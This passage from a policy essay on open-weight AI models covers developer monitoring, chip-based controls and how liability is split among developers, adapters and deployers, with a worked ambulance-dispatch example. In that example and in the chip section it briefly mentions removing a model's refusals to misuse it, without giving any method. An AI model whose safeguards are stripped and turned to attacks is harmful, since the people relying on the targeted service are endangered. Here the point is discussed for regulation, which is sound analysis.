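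Developers can get some indirect information about downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that they monitor comparable hosted models for abuse, examine publicly posted variants and share warnings with other companies. These methods may reveal a new type of misuse, but they rarely identify who is responsible.

### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

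Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may reduce oversight more than it reduces risk. People who lose access to a model could turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or unapproved tools, and regulators would see less of what they do. Countries without the chips to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

His evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people evading restrictions, but they don't show how many people gave up, or what happens when a developer withholds a model. The survey was also about public AI tools, and using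 those is mostly a different matter from running open weights at home.

The argument also works better against restrictions on hosts than against restrictions on publication. Someone who runs a model on a private machine is already unmonitored, but might have used a hosted service that keeps records if the developer had never published the weights. If a government instead forbids American cloud companies to run an already public model, their customers may well move to private machines or foreign clouds. Heavy logging duties could have the same effect, so legislators should weigh each new duty on hosts against the number of customers it would drive away. Gomes himself accepts that access limits can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities.

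His alternative is to build checks into AI chips. New chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and periodically confirm that they comply. Chips already in use would lack these features for years, and governments could abuse the controls to watch or shut down lawful work. The proposal also has a gap similar to the one he finds in the AI Act: it would miss the removal of a model's refusals, which takes far too little computation to count as a large training run. And if the most capable models ran only on approved installations, people could no longer download and use them freely.

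### How liability divides along the chain

Regulators' fines go to the state, so injured people usually have to claim compensation in court. Under ordinary negligence law, they must show that a particular company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. This is hard when the developer, adapter and deployer each hold part of the evidence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires victims to prove a defect but not carelessness. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer.

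The directive exempts free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a product, the business is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away its weights to attract customers to a paid service. Gomes expects commercial distributors, including cloud providers and platforms, to be liable, though the directive holds distributors liable only in limited circumstances. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not harm from being refused a loan.

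When several companies are at fault, how much each one pays depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose a court sets damages at $10 million and assigns 10% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the adapter and 30% to the deployer, but the adapter is nearly bankrupt and can pay only $1 million.

| Payer | Each pays only its own share | Joint liability, shortfall split by fault |
|---|---|---|
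| Developer | $1 million | $2.25 million |
| Adapter | $1 million | $1 million |
| Deployer | $3 million | $6.75 million |
| Victims receive | $5 million | $10 million |

Joint liability protects victims better, but it worries wealthy developers because a victim can demand the full sum from any one liable company and leave it to recover the rest from the others. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose who adapts the model or check that they have insurance.

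### Strict liability for developers or liability for deployers

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make developers liable for the worst accidents. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any twelve months. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

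Under the bill, a developer that publishes weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any deployment or adapted version. Deployers, universities and cloud providers would be exempt from the bill's strict liability, though victims could still bring other claims against them. The bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's costs, as Meta's licence does.

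The Future of Life Institute argues that outsiders cannot prove what went wrong inside a developer's lab, and that developers push responsibility onto small companies with little ability to test or repair a model. For open models, this argument is strongest before release, when only the developer can decide whether to publish. A developer that expected to pay damages for a catastrophe would have reason to test a copy thoroughly with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the model if it proved dangerous.

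After release, the developer would remain liable for copies it could neither monitor nor repair. If a published model had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a covered harm worth $1 billion, the expected cost over five years would be about $5 million. A company that can afford to train with $10^{26}$ operations could pay that. Uncertainty is the main deterrent, because nobody knows the true probability and a single catastrophe could cost far more. Most copies would also bring the developer no revenue to pay for insurance. The bill would probably discourage American developers from openly releasing frontier models, without affecting smaller models. It would deter Chinese developers less, because an American court would struggle to collect damages from them.

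Making only the deployer liable has nearly the opposite effect. Developers could publish without worrying about deployers' mistakes, and deployers would have a reason to test products and reject badly documented ones. This suits ordinary harms, because a bank knows what it is using a model for and the developer does not. But the deployer may have no way to find a fault in the weights, and a developer that never pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. If the deployer is a criminal, victims may have nobody to sue.

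Legislators can set different rules for different models. Gomes cites a 2025 proposal from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk open models from liability for other people's misuse. Legislators could combine that shield with strict liability for the few models that might cause a catastrophe, and hold adapters and deployers responsible for the faults they introduce.

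### One chain under each rule

Imagine that an American lab publishes a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A European software company fine-tunes it to rank emergency calls, and a public ambulance service uses the product. The fine-tuned model ranks some heart attacks too low, and patients suffer lasting harm because ambulances arrive late. In a separate case, an anonymous criminal strips the original model's refusals and uses it to disable the dispatch system. Each row of the table assumes that its rule is in force where the harm occurs:

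| Rule | 40 patients harmed | 600 seriously harmed in a year | Anonymous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, probably the software company or ambulance service | Same | The attacker, if found |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Software company and ambulance service, if they broke their duties | Same | Neither, unless the system's security was inadequate |
| EU product liability | Software company, without proof of carelessness | Same | Software company, if poor security made its product defective |
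| Liability on deployers alone | Ambulance service | Ambulance service | The attacker, if found |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Nobody new | The lab, if the harm was foreseeable | The lab, if the attack was foreseeable and disrupted the service badly enough |

The lab could also face a penalty under the AI Act if it had neglected the safety duties for models with systemic risk, whether or not anyone was hurt.

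Rules on use work well for the 40 patients because they apply to the two organisations that chose to put the model into an ambulance service and could have tested it on past calls. The strict liability bill adds nothing until there are 500 serious injuries, at which point the lab may owe compensation for a fault that the software company introduced. In the anonymous attack, the bill makes someone who can pay liable, whereas the victims may get nothing under a rule that relies on finding the attacker.

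Each of these claims depends on evidence. If the ambulance service keeps its logs for only the six months the AI Act requires and notices the pattern after a year, the logs for the first patients may already be gone.
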